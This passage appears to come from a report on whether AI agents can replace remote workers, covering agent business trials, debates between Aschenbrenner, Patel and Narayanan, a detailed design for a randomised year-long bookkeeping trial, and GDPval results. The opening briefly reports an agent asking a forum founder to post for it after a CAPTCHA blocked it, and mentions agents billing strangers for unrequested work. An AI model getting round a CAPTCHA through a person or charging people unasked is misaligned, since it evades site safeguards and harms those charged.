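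Individuals were surprisingly willing to help an agent that asked them properly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and asked whether it could mention GutCheck on his forum. He agreed within a few hours. When a CAPTCHA stopped the agent from posting, it asked him to post instead, and he agreed. TestFi also changed its payment arrangements for the agent after they exchanged emails. These small successes suggest that agents can get individual people to cooperate.

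### What three days can show about a few months

Some of 褚's readers dismissed the July trial as an advertisement because it was a single run with no comparison group, and because human founders could rarely have raised revenue in 24 hours either. The criticism is fair if the trial is meant to measure profit. Suleyman's test gives an agent a few months, in which it could drop ads that don't work, collect reviews and win repeat orders.

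But more time helps only if each sale eventually brings in more than it costs. Fable spent about $112 for every $79 order of its energy-code reports. At that rate, it would have lost far more than $134 over six months. But part of the $112 must have gone on setting up the business and trying out ads, which a sensible agent would not have to pay for again with every order. A trial of a few weeks would probably show whether the cost per order was falling, and would be much cheaper than a full test.

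Short trials are better at exposing misconduct, because an agent that will bill strangers for unrequested work may do it within three days. A longer test would give the agent more opportunities to do so, but the agent would also be more likely to lose its email and payment accounts.

Other faults take longer to appear. In the original vending simulation, most models kept selling for at least a month before they misread a delivery or lost track of the business, so a 77-hour trial would have missed nearly all of those breakdowns. Customers can also usually dispute a card payment for weeks afterward, so when Andon Labs ended the trial, the agents could still have lost the $826 they had taken in.

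## The drop-in remote worker

Like a human employee, Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker wouldn't have to think of a product or find people to buy it. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines an agent that joins a company like any new hire, messages its colleagues on Slack, attends video calls and uses the company's software. If given a large project, it would work alone for the equivalent of several weeks and return it finished.

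### From chatbot to colleague

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4 already had enough raw intelligence to do a good part of many people's jobs, but that three fairly basic handicaps held it back. One was that it had no information about its employer. He compared it to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago, hasn't read the files or met the team, and will be much more useful in a month. He thought a model that could take in the company's documents and old messages might become more useful in the same way.

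GPT-4 also couldn't work for long. Aschenbrenner assumed a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equal to a few minutes of human thought, while most valuable office work takes days or months. He suspected a little extra training might teach a model to plan, notice its mistakes and try again.

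Finally, GPT-4 could only exchange text messages, but to do a job it would have to use a computer as people do.

Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would suddenly become much more valuable once developers removed these handicaps. Suppose the lamp business has grown and pays a remote bookkeeper, Helen, $60,000 a year. An agent that can do half her work will save the firm $30,000 only if somebody divides up the job, connects the agent to the accounts and checks the results. If that costs $40,000, the firm may not bother. An agent that could read Helen's files and take over everything would need no such preparation, and would save her whole salary minus its running costs. A modest improvement in the model could therefore make it much more valuable. Aschenbrenner thought this might happen before firms had finished adapting to the weaker models. He also admitted that progress could stop at "merely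 expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

### Four ways to replace a bookkeeper

Someone who says that AI can replace Helen may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What happens to Helen's work |
|---|---|
| Doing a task | An agent matches one month's payments to the invoices |
| Doing most of the tasks | An agent does 18 of the 20 things on her list, and she does the rest and checks its work |
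| Holding the job | Helen leaves, and an agent deals with whatever comes up, including things that were never on the list |
| Making the post unnecessary | The firm adopts a payment system that records every sale and bill automatically, so there is hardly any bookkeeping left |

An agent is a drop-in worker only if it holds the job. One that does most of the tasks may still be far from that, because the tasks it can't do may be the reason the firm needs somebody who understands the accounts. The tasks that make up a job also change. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at the research group tried agents on three pieces of real work and gave even odds that they would manage the hardest by about early 2029. But the writer did not expect to be out of a job by then. If an AI gets better at preparing questions for a podcast, for example, a person can spend more time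 asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

Technology has more often made jobs unnecessary than taken them over. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) write in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. Telegraph operators disappeared because newer technology made telegrams obsolete. Something similar happened to workers at Chegg, a homework-help company, when AI reduced demand for its service. No AI took over their jobs, so a search for drop-in workers at Chegg would have missed AI's effect on the company.

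### Why remote jobs

Aschenbrenner uses remote work as a rough definition of cognitive work. A remote employee receives and produces everything through a computer, so an agent with the same accounts has the same means of doing the job, and its lack of a body would not explain a failure.

A test limited to remote jobs leaves out a lot of work, including that of the baristas in Stockholm and the shop assistants in San Francisco. Aschenbrenner thought robotics might take longer. Some remote jobs also legally require a person. For example, a doctor who sees patients by video needs a licence. Aschenbrenner expected regulation to slow the use of AI in medicine and law. Remote jobs may also be unusually easy for AI, since employers are probably more willing to let people work from home if others can explain and check the work in writing.

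### What a drop-in worker would prove

The argument that such a worker would have general ability depends mainly on the term "drop-in". Accounting software already does much of what bookkeepers once did by hand, but people had to rearrange their work around it. A drop-in worker has to fit into a company that has made no special preparations. It has to find out how that company does things, deal with colleagues who give incomplete instructions, and cope with problems its developer didn't foresee. The imaginary Kludge AI, which can't apply what it learned in one field to another, would soon get stuck.

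Holding one job would still be weak evidence of AGI. Bookkeeping, for example, is similar in most firms, so a developer could have an agent practise on thousands of simulated sets of accounts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out, in an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), that AI companies were paying for this kind of practice with web browsers and Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He argued that the practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

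The choice may be less stark, because a developer pays for the practice once and can then sell the skill to millions of customers. An agent could hold many common jobs this way without being very general. It would be much more impressive if the same agent kept Helen's books, edited a magazine and managed a building project, using some software it had never seen before.

### Patel's objection about learning

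Patel doubts that present models can hold even one ordinary job for long. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he wrote that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. A human editor who started at that level would improve with feedback, but the models started from the same level each time.

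He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil try once, sending her away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong for the next pupil. No notes, however good, would enable a beginner to play well. Models can learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for the next ones, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Programming agents try to keep such lessons by summarising long sessions, but Claude Code often undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

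Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, although models could do many of the separate tasks. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him that the problem was important, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

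The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on Patel's essay that people probably learn at work by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. On this view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are matters of degree and shrinking. Greenblatt also thought most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. In mid-2025, agents writing software were more often confused than lacking experience.

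Another possible answer is to let the model keep all its experience in working memory. Patel considers this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, noting that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it has read. At Aschenbrenner's rate, six months of human thought is about 6.2 million tokens, which would take up about 2 terabytes. A single worker would therefore need about 14 times as much memory as the model itself takes up, not counting any documents it reads.

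Engineers can compress this memory, and Patel doesn't think it is the main obstacle. Turning one worker's experience into a lasting skill is harder, because permanent training usually requires far more examples than one job provides. One method he considers promising is to train the model to give the same responses without a session's record that it would give with it. If that works, an agent could spend a week on a job and keep what it had learned.

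Models had become far more capable by November 2026, but Patel still held to the objection. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says of GPT-6 that it "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", referring to some of the most famous problems in mathematics. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because progress in AI research is relatively easy to measure, so AI can get good at it. Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024 that automating AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. If they are right, AI will first take over one specialised remote job, AI research, and that research will then produce the general remote worker.

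### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about organisations

Patel thinks firms have been slow to change because it is hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because managers are too "stodgy". Narayanan and Kapoor attribute more of the delay to the firms. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk by Narayanan, compares the drop-in worker to the first attempts to electrify factories. A steam engine used to drive all the machines in a factory through belts and gears. Owners tried replacing it with electric power and changing nothing else, which didn't work. It took about 40 years to learn to send power wherever it was needed and to rearrange factories around the assembly line. Narayanan expects AI to require decades of similar changes.

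Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software engineering, because agents are especially good at programming and face few regulations there. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and answering for the result. Before agents, building was perhaps a third of the work. If agents made it instantaneous, the same engineers could produce at most 50% more, because the other two-thirds would take as long as before. This fits a study they cite, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, in which agents increased the code developers wrote eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

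Narayanan and Kapoor also looked for engineers who had lost their jobs to AI and found that companies tended to blame AI for cuts they were making for financial reasons. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to report whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. This is good evidence that firms were not yet replacing whole groups of employees with agents, but weaker evidence about hiring, where Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effect would mostly appear. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

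The comparison with electricity is weak because a drop-in worker could, by definition, read a company's files, ask a colleague how the invoices work and change its habits to suit the office, none of which an electric motor can do. It would therefore do much of the adapting that factory owners had to do themselves. The comparison is more convincing as a description of today's agents than as an argument that nobody can build a better one. It also supports the view, which Aschenbrenner could accept, that an agent that exactly replaces Helen is worth about as much as she is, and that the largest gains may come later, when firms reorganise.

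Reliability is a more serious obstacle. If an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, an employer can give it only those, but if it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worries more than Narayanan does about sudden change, debated him in 2025 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Cotra suggested that models might be unreliable because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. If so, reliability could improve quickly once models acquired them. Narayanan said it would be "a big shift" if a general personal assistant good enough for him to want to use arrived in 2025 or 2026. In July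 2026 he still thought that an agent could have only two of the three properties that Helen's replacement would need: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that society can choose to keep people accountable for important decisions, however capable AI becomes. That choice could well prevent an agent from holding a job, but it wouldn't affect whether the agent could do the work.

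### Whether AI should be compared to an employee

Some doubt that the employee is a useful comparison. Narayanan told Cotra that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that when AI takes over some of them, employers quickly redefine the job around what is left. Helen's successor might spend her time checking agents and advising managers. The agent would never have held Helen's old job, because that job would have gradually disappeared while she was still doing it. Davis's point that technology transforms the process it enters supports the same conclusion.

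An agent also has abilities that no employee has. Patel imagines copies of one AI working throughout the economy and pooling what they learn, so that in effect a single worker learns every job. A trial of one agent in one job wouldn't test this. An agent's failure as a drop-in worker therefore doesn't prove that AI won't change the economy. A success would still be informative, because it would show that the agent can cope with arrangements that people made for each other.

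### The three handicaps in late 2026

The limit on how long agents can work has eased the most. In February 2026, Epoch AI expected that by the end of the year agents would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about a day. As of December, they often finish tasks that long or longer.

Computer use was further behind. Epoch AI reported that when agents had to work by looking at a screen, the tasks they could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the main tests, which are mostly about software. Both lengths were doubling about twice a year, which put computer use roughly three years behind. Patel blames the lack of places to practise. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming problem, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of such websites instead, and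 progress may well speed up as agents get better at programming and do more of the building. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench could already use a browser well enough to set up businesses and buy advertisements.

Agents have also become better at learning about an employer, but mostly by keeping notes. Platformer describes Town, an assistant that starts by compiling a file on its user's work, habits and closest colleagues. This helps on the first day of a job, but Patel's saxophone pupils also had notes and still couldn't play. Notes are also useless if an agent forgets to read them, as Luna did with its own attendance policy. Learning that lasts was still a research problem in 2026. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* is an interview with two researchers who founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

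### How the job differs from the money test

Helen's employer decides what the business sells, finds the customers and pays the bills in a bad month. An agent doing her job needs to understand what other people want, fit in with their work and know when to ask a question. An agent in a money test has to choose its own goals and persuade strangers to buy something. Fable's eleven sales are some evidence of the abilities a money test requires, but very little evidence of whether it could keep a firm's accounts for a year. An agent might also fail a money test and still do Helen's job well, since many excellent employees are bad at running a business.

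Competition matters less in a job than in business. As Narayanan notes, an AI that everyone can use gives no business an advantage, but Helen's accounts are just as correct if every other firm has the same bookkeeper. The standard for the job may still rise, because employers will give the easy work to AI and expect more of whoever does the rest.

Jobs are probably also easier to train for than building a company. A developer can simulate a set of accounts and mark the agent's work the same day. Patel points out that nobody can do this for a company, because the outcome depends on the real world and may take years to appear. Agents will therefore probably hold ordinary remote jobs before they can reliably start profitable businesses. But the more an agent has practised a job, the less its success shows about how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

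## How to design a trial that replaces a whole job

A convincing whole-job trial needs a few hundred similar vacancies, each randomly assigned to an AI or a person. If Helen's employer gave her job to an agent for a year, the result might depend on the firm having unusually tidy accounts or an unusually patient manager, and nobody would know how a new human bookkeeper would have done there in the same year.

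Surveys of employers can't replace a trial. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of 275 customer service leaders said their organisations had cut human staff because of AI. In another survey, described in Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), 55% of firms concluded that such cuts had not been worth it, because the AI needed more supervision than expected. Neither survey can show how people would have done in the same jobs.

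Researchers have run randomised trials of AI on parts of real jobs. The AI they tested is old by the standards of late 2026, but a whole-job trial can still borrow their methods. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice of the two. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed a 2024 experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which 302 of 647 customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled simple chats. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that used AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment.

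### Choosing employers and assigning vacancies

The trial should cover one kind of job, such as full-time remote bookkeeping at American firms with 10 to 500 employees. A claim about remote work in general would need similar trials in several unrelated occupations.

The testers should draw vacancies at random from job advertisements and invite the employers who posted them, because employers who volunteer are unlikely to be typical. According to *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026), the firms willing to run workplace experiments tend to be large and well resourced. Such firms probably have better written procedures, which would help an agent. If 5% of employers accept, the testers will need to invite 6,320 to fill 316 posts. They should also publish how the firms that refused differ from those that joined.

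Employers might also hold back the vacancies they think an AI would fill badly. METR (2026) had a similar problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. The programmers listed their tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and METR concluded that its results were unreliable. Each employer should therefore commit to a vacancy and list its duties before learning which kind of worker it will get.

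METR also found that some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. A trial that barred human bookkeepers from using AI would have the same problem, so the bookkeepers should have whatever tools their employer normally allows. The trial then compares an agent working alone with a person using AI, which is the choice a real employer faces.

Once the employers have committed, the researchers group firms of similar size that use similar accounting software, and a computer assigns half the vacancies in each group to the agent and half to people. Each employer should contribute only one vacancy, because if a firm had both an agent and a human bookkeeper, the human could end up correcting the agent's work.

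Experiments on this scale have been run before. In Nigeria, Anderson and McKenzie randomly assigned small firms to get help either hiring a worker with accounting or marketing skills or contracting the work out. The experiment also tested training and consulting. According to a World Bank blog, the sample was 753 firms with 2 to 15 workers. Musa and Sonnenstuhl (2025) set up their own firm in Lagos and hired 600 people for several months. Testers who own the firm can control much more, but a firm set up for an experiment is a poor place to learn how an agent copes with an ordinary firm.

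If an employer drops the agent after a week and hires a person, the post has to stay in the AI group and count as a failure. Otherwise the AI group would shrink to the posts where the agent was doing well.

### The first day

Human and AI workers should start with the same documents, accounts, spending limits and person to ask for help. The easiest way to ensure this is for every employer to prepare its onboarding before the computer assigns the vacancy to a person or an agent. Otherwise, a manager who knew an agent was coming might write it a ten-page guide that a human bookkeeper wouldn't get. The testers can connect the agent to the firm's email and accounting software, much as an employer would give a person a laptop, but they shouldn't write it instructions specific to that firm.

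Colleagues should know that the new bookkeeper is an AI. They should have a written promise that nobody will lose a job because of the result, since people who fear for their jobs have a reason to let the AI fail. In both groups, colleagues should ask the new bookkeeper for whatever they would ask any bookkeeper and record any help they give.

### Why the trial should last a year

Some of a bookkeeper's duties, such as preparing the annual accounts, come up once a year. If they are spread evenly over the year, a three-month trial will include only a quarter of them. Other duties arise without warning, such as dealing with a criminal who pretends to be a supplier with new bank details. If a firm faces this once a year on average, it has a 22% chance of facing it within three months and a 63% chance within twelve. In a year-long trial with 158 agents, about 100 would face it at least once.

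Rare duties matter because small risks add up. Suppose a job has 50 duties, and an agent has a 98% chance of doing each one properly. If the duties are independent, its chance of doing them all properly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Someone who tested any single duty would think the agent nearly perfect, but it would get something wrong in almost two-thirds of such jobs. To have an 85% chance of getting everything right, it would need to be 99.7% reliable at each duty.

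People make mistakes too, and most mistakes don't get anyone fired, so 36% isn't a forecast of how many employers would keep the agent. Failures may also cluster. If one badly organised firm caused several and other firms caused none, more than 36% of posts would be free of them. But the calculation does show how much it helps to notice mistakes. If the agent caught and corrected four out of five of its own errors, its reliability at each duty would rise to 99.6%, and its chance of getting all 50 right to 82%.

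With the employers' permission, testers can also stage rare events. For example, they could send every bookkeeper in both groups a false message about a supplier's bank details, on a date that nobody else at the firm knows, and stop any resulting payment.

Some damage appears only after the work is finished. The lender that Choi and colleagues studied had AI call a random group of late borrowers for the first five days before people took over. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers had from a similar group. People narrowed the gap to 0.8 points by day 30, but it hardly shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers first called by AI were also slightly more likely to miss later payments. A bookkeeper's mistakes can stay hidden until a tax inspection, so testers should check the accounts again at least six months after the trial.

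### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Work accepted | Outside accountants check a random sample of each bookkeeper's work |
| Errors | The cost of each mistake, and who found it |
| Supervisor's time | A daily record during one randomly chosen week each month |
| Colleagues' extra work | The same records, checked against the edit history in the accounting software |
| Whether the manager would keep the worker | A decision with real consequences at the end of the year |

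A single measure could mislead. At Alibaba, the chats that the AI agent finished alone were about 65% shorter than similar chats handled by people, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. But customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale, which a firm that tracked only speed and repeat contacts would have missed.

The time records matter because the help each worker needs can change which one is cheaper. Suppose an agent costs $20,000 a year to run and replaces a bookkeeper paid $60,000, so it appears to save $40,000. If the agent needs six more hours a week of a manager's time at $50 an hour, and ten more of colleagues' time at $30, the extra help costs $31,200 a year and the saving falls to $8,800.

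The main outcome should be whether the manager would keep the worker, because managers making that decision consider the whole job, including things the testers didn't think to measure. But managers may be happy to keep a cheap agent that does half the job, so the testers should charge every employer $60,000, whether the worker is a human or an agent. With 158 agents, this would leave about $6.3 million after running costs to pay for checks, insurance and temporary replacements. In return for paying a human salary for an agent, employers would get insurance against its mistakes and a promise of a human replacement if it failed.

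The decision to keep or drop a worker also has to be equally easy in both groups. Managers may keep a mediocre person because dismissing someone is unpleasant, but few would feel guilty about dropping an agent. If every worker, human or agent, starts on a 12-month contract, the manager only has to decide whether to renew it, and that decision should be binding. Renewal is a better measure than whether the worker is still there, because only people resign. Jabarian and Henkel cite an estimate that up to 60% of American call-centre workers leave every year. When a human bookkeeper resigns, the testers should ask the manager whether he would have renewed the contract.

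### How many posts the trial needs

No trial can prove that an agent is exactly as good as a person, because a small enough difference could always go undetected. An ordinary test for a difference is also unsuitable, since it might find none only because the trial was too small.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a new treatment is cheaper or has fewer side effects than the old one, and so only needs to be about as effective. As *A Bayesian framework to evaluate non-inferiority in randomized controlled trials* explains, they run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether any loss of effectiveness is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

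Suppose managers would keep 85% of human bookkeepers, and everyone agrees to tolerate a shortfall of up to 10 percentage points for agents. The number of posts needed in each group is:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 158

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false pass to 5%, which is the chance that agents pass by luck if managers would really keep only 75% of them. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, which means that agents exactly as good as people have an 80% chance of passing. The middle part of the formula measures how much chance affects the results of the two groups, and the 0.10 is the margin. The calculation assumes that the two groups are equally good, a convention described in *Superiority and non-inferiority*.

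Other assumptions give very different numbers:

| Assumptions | Posts in each group |
|---|---|
| As above | 158 |
| A 2.5% risk of a false pass, as is common in medicine | 201 |
| Managers would really keep 82% of agents | 348 |
| A margin of 5 points | 631 |

When the trial ends, the testers calculate a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference between the groups. According to *Through the looking glass*, the new product passes only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin. Suppose the margin is a shortfall of 10 percentage points and managers keep 134 of the 158 people. They then have to keep at least 130 of the 158 agents for the AI to pass, because the trial can rule out a true shortfall of 10 points only if the observed shortfall is below about 3.

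A margin of 10 percentage points is normal in medicine. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* found a median of 10 points among trials that counted successes and failures. The standard treatment in those trials succeeded 82% of the time on average. In *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the median was 8. A sceptic could reasonably object that 10 points would let failed hires rise from 15 in 100 to 25, an increase of two-thirds. *Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends asking doctors and patients for the smallest difference that would matter to them. The testers could ask managers who employ bookkeepers the same question, before any of them know which worker they will get.

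The 85% is also a guess. If managers kept only 75% of human bookkeepers, the trial would need 232 posts in each group for the same power, and a 10-point margin might no longer seem right. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* proposes setting the margin in advance for each possible result in the comparison group, so that nobody can choose a convenient margin later.

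All 158 agents would run on the same model, so a misunderstanding about a new tax form could affect every firm in the same week. The result would therefore be good evidence about that model's bookkeeping that year, but weaker evidence about other models or years.

### When colleagues quietly cover for the AI

Suppose the agent keeps recording returned lamps as new sales, and a sales assistant corrects the entries every Friday. The manager sees accurate accounts and renews the agent's contract. The assistant may not think of this as helping with an experiment, since correcting the entries is less trouble than explaining the problem again. People also cover for new human employees, so the testers have to measure how much more help the agents get than new employees do.

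The partial trials show how much work an agent can pass to other people. Wang and colleagues report that only 35% of the 11,069 chats Alibaba gave its agent ended without a human taking over, although the company had chosen simple ones. When the agent handed over a technical problem, customers were about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, but the chats took 19% longer. Judging the agent by customer satisfaction alone would have credited it with work done by the people who took over.

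In the hiring experiment, AI interviewers reached remote applicants sooner, but recruiters then had to review interviews they hadn't conducted. Among applicants who eventually started work, the median wait between the first interview contact and the hiring decision was 6.7 days with an AI interviewer and 2.6 days with a human. Huxiu reports that after Commonwealth Bank in Australia introduced an AI system to answer customers, calls to its human staff rose and the bank reversed 45 job cuts.

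An agent can also benefit its colleagues. The Alibaba workers who supervised the agent got slightly higher ratings in the chats they handled themselves, apparently because they could give those chats more attention. A fair trial should count benefits like this as well as the extra work the agent creates.

Asking colleagues how much they helped won't be enough, because people forget small favours, and METR found that programmers struggled to record their time when doing several things at once. Accounting software often records who changed each entry, which would reveal the sales assistant's Friday corrections. The testers could also have colleagues at every firm send mistakes back to the bookkeeper, instead of correcting them, during a few randomly chosen weeks. If the accounts get much worse in those weeks at firms with an AI bookkeeper, but not at firms with a human one, colleagues have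 been covering for the AI. An outside accountant should check payments during those weeks to prevent serious harm.

### When the employer changes the job

A manager who finds that the agent is bad at chasing late payments may give that duty to somebody else. This may be good management, but if the manager keeps reassigning duties all year, the agent could end up with an easier job than Helen's, and the manager might be happy to keep the agent in it.

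Every three months, the testers should check who now does each duty on the original list. If someone else has taken over a duty because the bookkeeper did it badly, that counts as a failure, whether the bookkeeper is a person or an agent. If more than a fifth of the duties have moved for that reason, the testers could record the bookkeeper as not kept on, whatever the manager decides. Testing whether firms gain by reorganising their work around an agent would require a separate group of employers who could change whatever they liked.

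### Who may know which worker is the AI

In a drug trial, researchers try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, which is called blinding. Nobody could hide for a year that a bookkeeper was an AI without lying to colleagues, who would probably find out on the first video call anyway. Knowing that a worker is an AI can greatly change how people respond to it. In an earlier study cited by Choi and colleagues, AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but their success rate fell by 80% if they said at the start of the call that they were AI.

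If customers or colleagues dislike dealing with an AI, the trial should count that against it, because it is a disadvantage in the job. The result should not depend on a manager's opinion of AI in general, and the effect of that opinion is hard to predict. Most recruiters in the hiring experiment expected AI interviews to be worse than human ones, but they gave higher scores to the applicants the AI had interviewed.

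The people who grade the work can be blinded even if the manager can't. The outside accountants should receive accounts and emails without names or any mention of AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a similar approach in an experiment on Upwork, a marketplace for remote workers. A specialist who saw only anonymous profiles helped decide which of 450 people would get further work.

The testers could also test how easily somebody else can take over the work. *Echoes of AI* (2025) measured how long programmers took to develop code further when it came from an unknown predecessor who might or might not have used AI. At the end of the year, a temporary bookkeeper could take over each set of accounts without knowing who had kept it. If closing the next month's accounts took much longer after an agent than after a person, the agent had left extra work that the manager might not have noticed.

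### Confidential records and expensive mistakes

A bookkeeper sees everyone's salary and can send money out of the firm. The AI's developer would have to promise not to train on the firms' data, and the researchers could publish results without naming employers. But employers should have no right to withdraw their results, or the most embarrassing failures would disappear from the trial.

Few employers would agree to pay for mistakes by a worker they hadn't chosen, so the testers should insure both groups on the same terms. They should also require a second person to approve any payment above a fixed amount, such as $1,000, as many firms already do. They should still record the full cost of every error, including the part insurance pays.

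### When a better model appears

Developers release new models every few months, so the agent will probably be out of date before the year ends. If the testers replace it halfway through, they will be comparing people with a mixture of two models. They should keep the same version throughout, and the developer must agree in advance to keep it available.

Researchers can test newer versions of the AI in additional posts. The lender in the debt collection study upgraded its AI five times. Each time, it ran the old and new versions side by side and randomly assigned cases to them, which let the researchers measure the improvement. The largest upgrade raised the share of debt collected by the fifth day by 3 percentage points.

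The trial should compare each new version with people, not just with the previous version. If each version is allowed to be up to 10 points worse than the last, managers might keep 75% of the agents running the first version, 65% of those running the second and 55% of those running the third, even though every version passed its test.

### A minimum design for both sides

A sceptic and a believer could probably both accept a trial with these rules:

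1. The testers draw vacancies for one kind of remote job at random, and assign at least 158 to a single version of an AI and 158 to people, with one vacancy per employer.
2. Employers list the duties and prepare the introduction before they know which worker they will get.
3. The trial lasts 12 months, and human hires may use their employer's normal AI tools.
4. Colleagues know who is an AI and record the help they give, and outside accountants grade the work without knowing who did it.
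5. Managers pay the same for either kind of worker and make a binding decision about renewal.
6. The testers publish the plan beforehand and every result afterwards.

For *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel published their plan on March 7, 2025, the first day of their experiment. They also asked recruiters to predict the results, but only after the experiment had ended. Nearly half the recruiters expected applicants interviewed by AI to be less likely to stay in the job for a month, and only 13% expected them to be more likely. Those applicants were 17% more likely to get a job and stay for a month. The sceptic and the believer in a whole-job trial should publish their own predictions before it begins.

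They should also agree on what each result will mean. If managers keep 134 of the 158 people, the AI passes if they also keep at least 130 agents. If they keep 105 agents or fewer, the true shortfall is very probably more than 10 percentage points and the sceptic wins. Anything in between is inconclusive. The sceptic could fairly add that a pass doesn't count if supervisors and colleagues together spend over, say, two hours a week more helping each agent than helping each person.

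The trial could start with 20 posts in each group. If managers wanted to replace most of the agents after three months but few of the people, the testers could stop and save most of the money. Stopping early only when the agents are failing doesn't make them more likely to pass by luck.

If the AI passes, the sceptic would have to accept that it can hold an ordinary bookkeeping job, though not that it can do every remote job. If it fails, the believer could still expect a newer model to succeed, but should have to name the model and a deadline.

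## What tests of AI on remote work have found

The best evidence comes from tests on pieces of remote work that take a person anywhere from an afternoon to weeks. Researchers can repeat these tests with each new model. No company or laboratory appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns whole jobs to AI agents and people. A few companies have given agents real jobs or used AI in place of staff, but most had nothing to compare the results with.

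### GDPval: professional tasks

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn their own work into test tasks. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and the 1,320 tasks take a professional about seven hours each. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives an example in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list.

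Other professionals in the same occupation then compare unlabeled work by the AI and a human. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025 with 47.6%. Patwardhan's team works for OpenAI, so the fact that a rival's model came first is some reassurance that they didn't design the test to favor their own. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

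Later scores are harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported results from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models' work. Claude Opus 5.5 led GDPval-AA v2.1 with 1,866 points, 9 more than the next model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 9-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Because none of the work compared is by humans, the ranking doesn't measure how often the best models now match a professional.

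GDPval's results are evidence that AI can do a task, which is the weakest of the four meanings of replacement. The test leaves out work that involves communicating with other people, using a firm's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. Helen, the bookkeeper in the earlier example, might have to ask a salesman why a payment is missing, and GDPval doesn't test that part of her job.

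The speed figures also show why an employer might still need the professional. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as people did. Patwardhan and colleagues then assumed that a professional checked each result and redid the task if it wasn't good enough. At GPT-5's success rate of 39%, this was only 1.12 times as fast as doing everything by hand. Their formula implies that running the model and checking its output took about 28% of the time a person would need for the task. If that share stayed the same, a success rate of 84.9% would make the work about 2.3 times as fast, or 1 ÷ (0.28 + 0.15). Most of the remaining time would go on checking.

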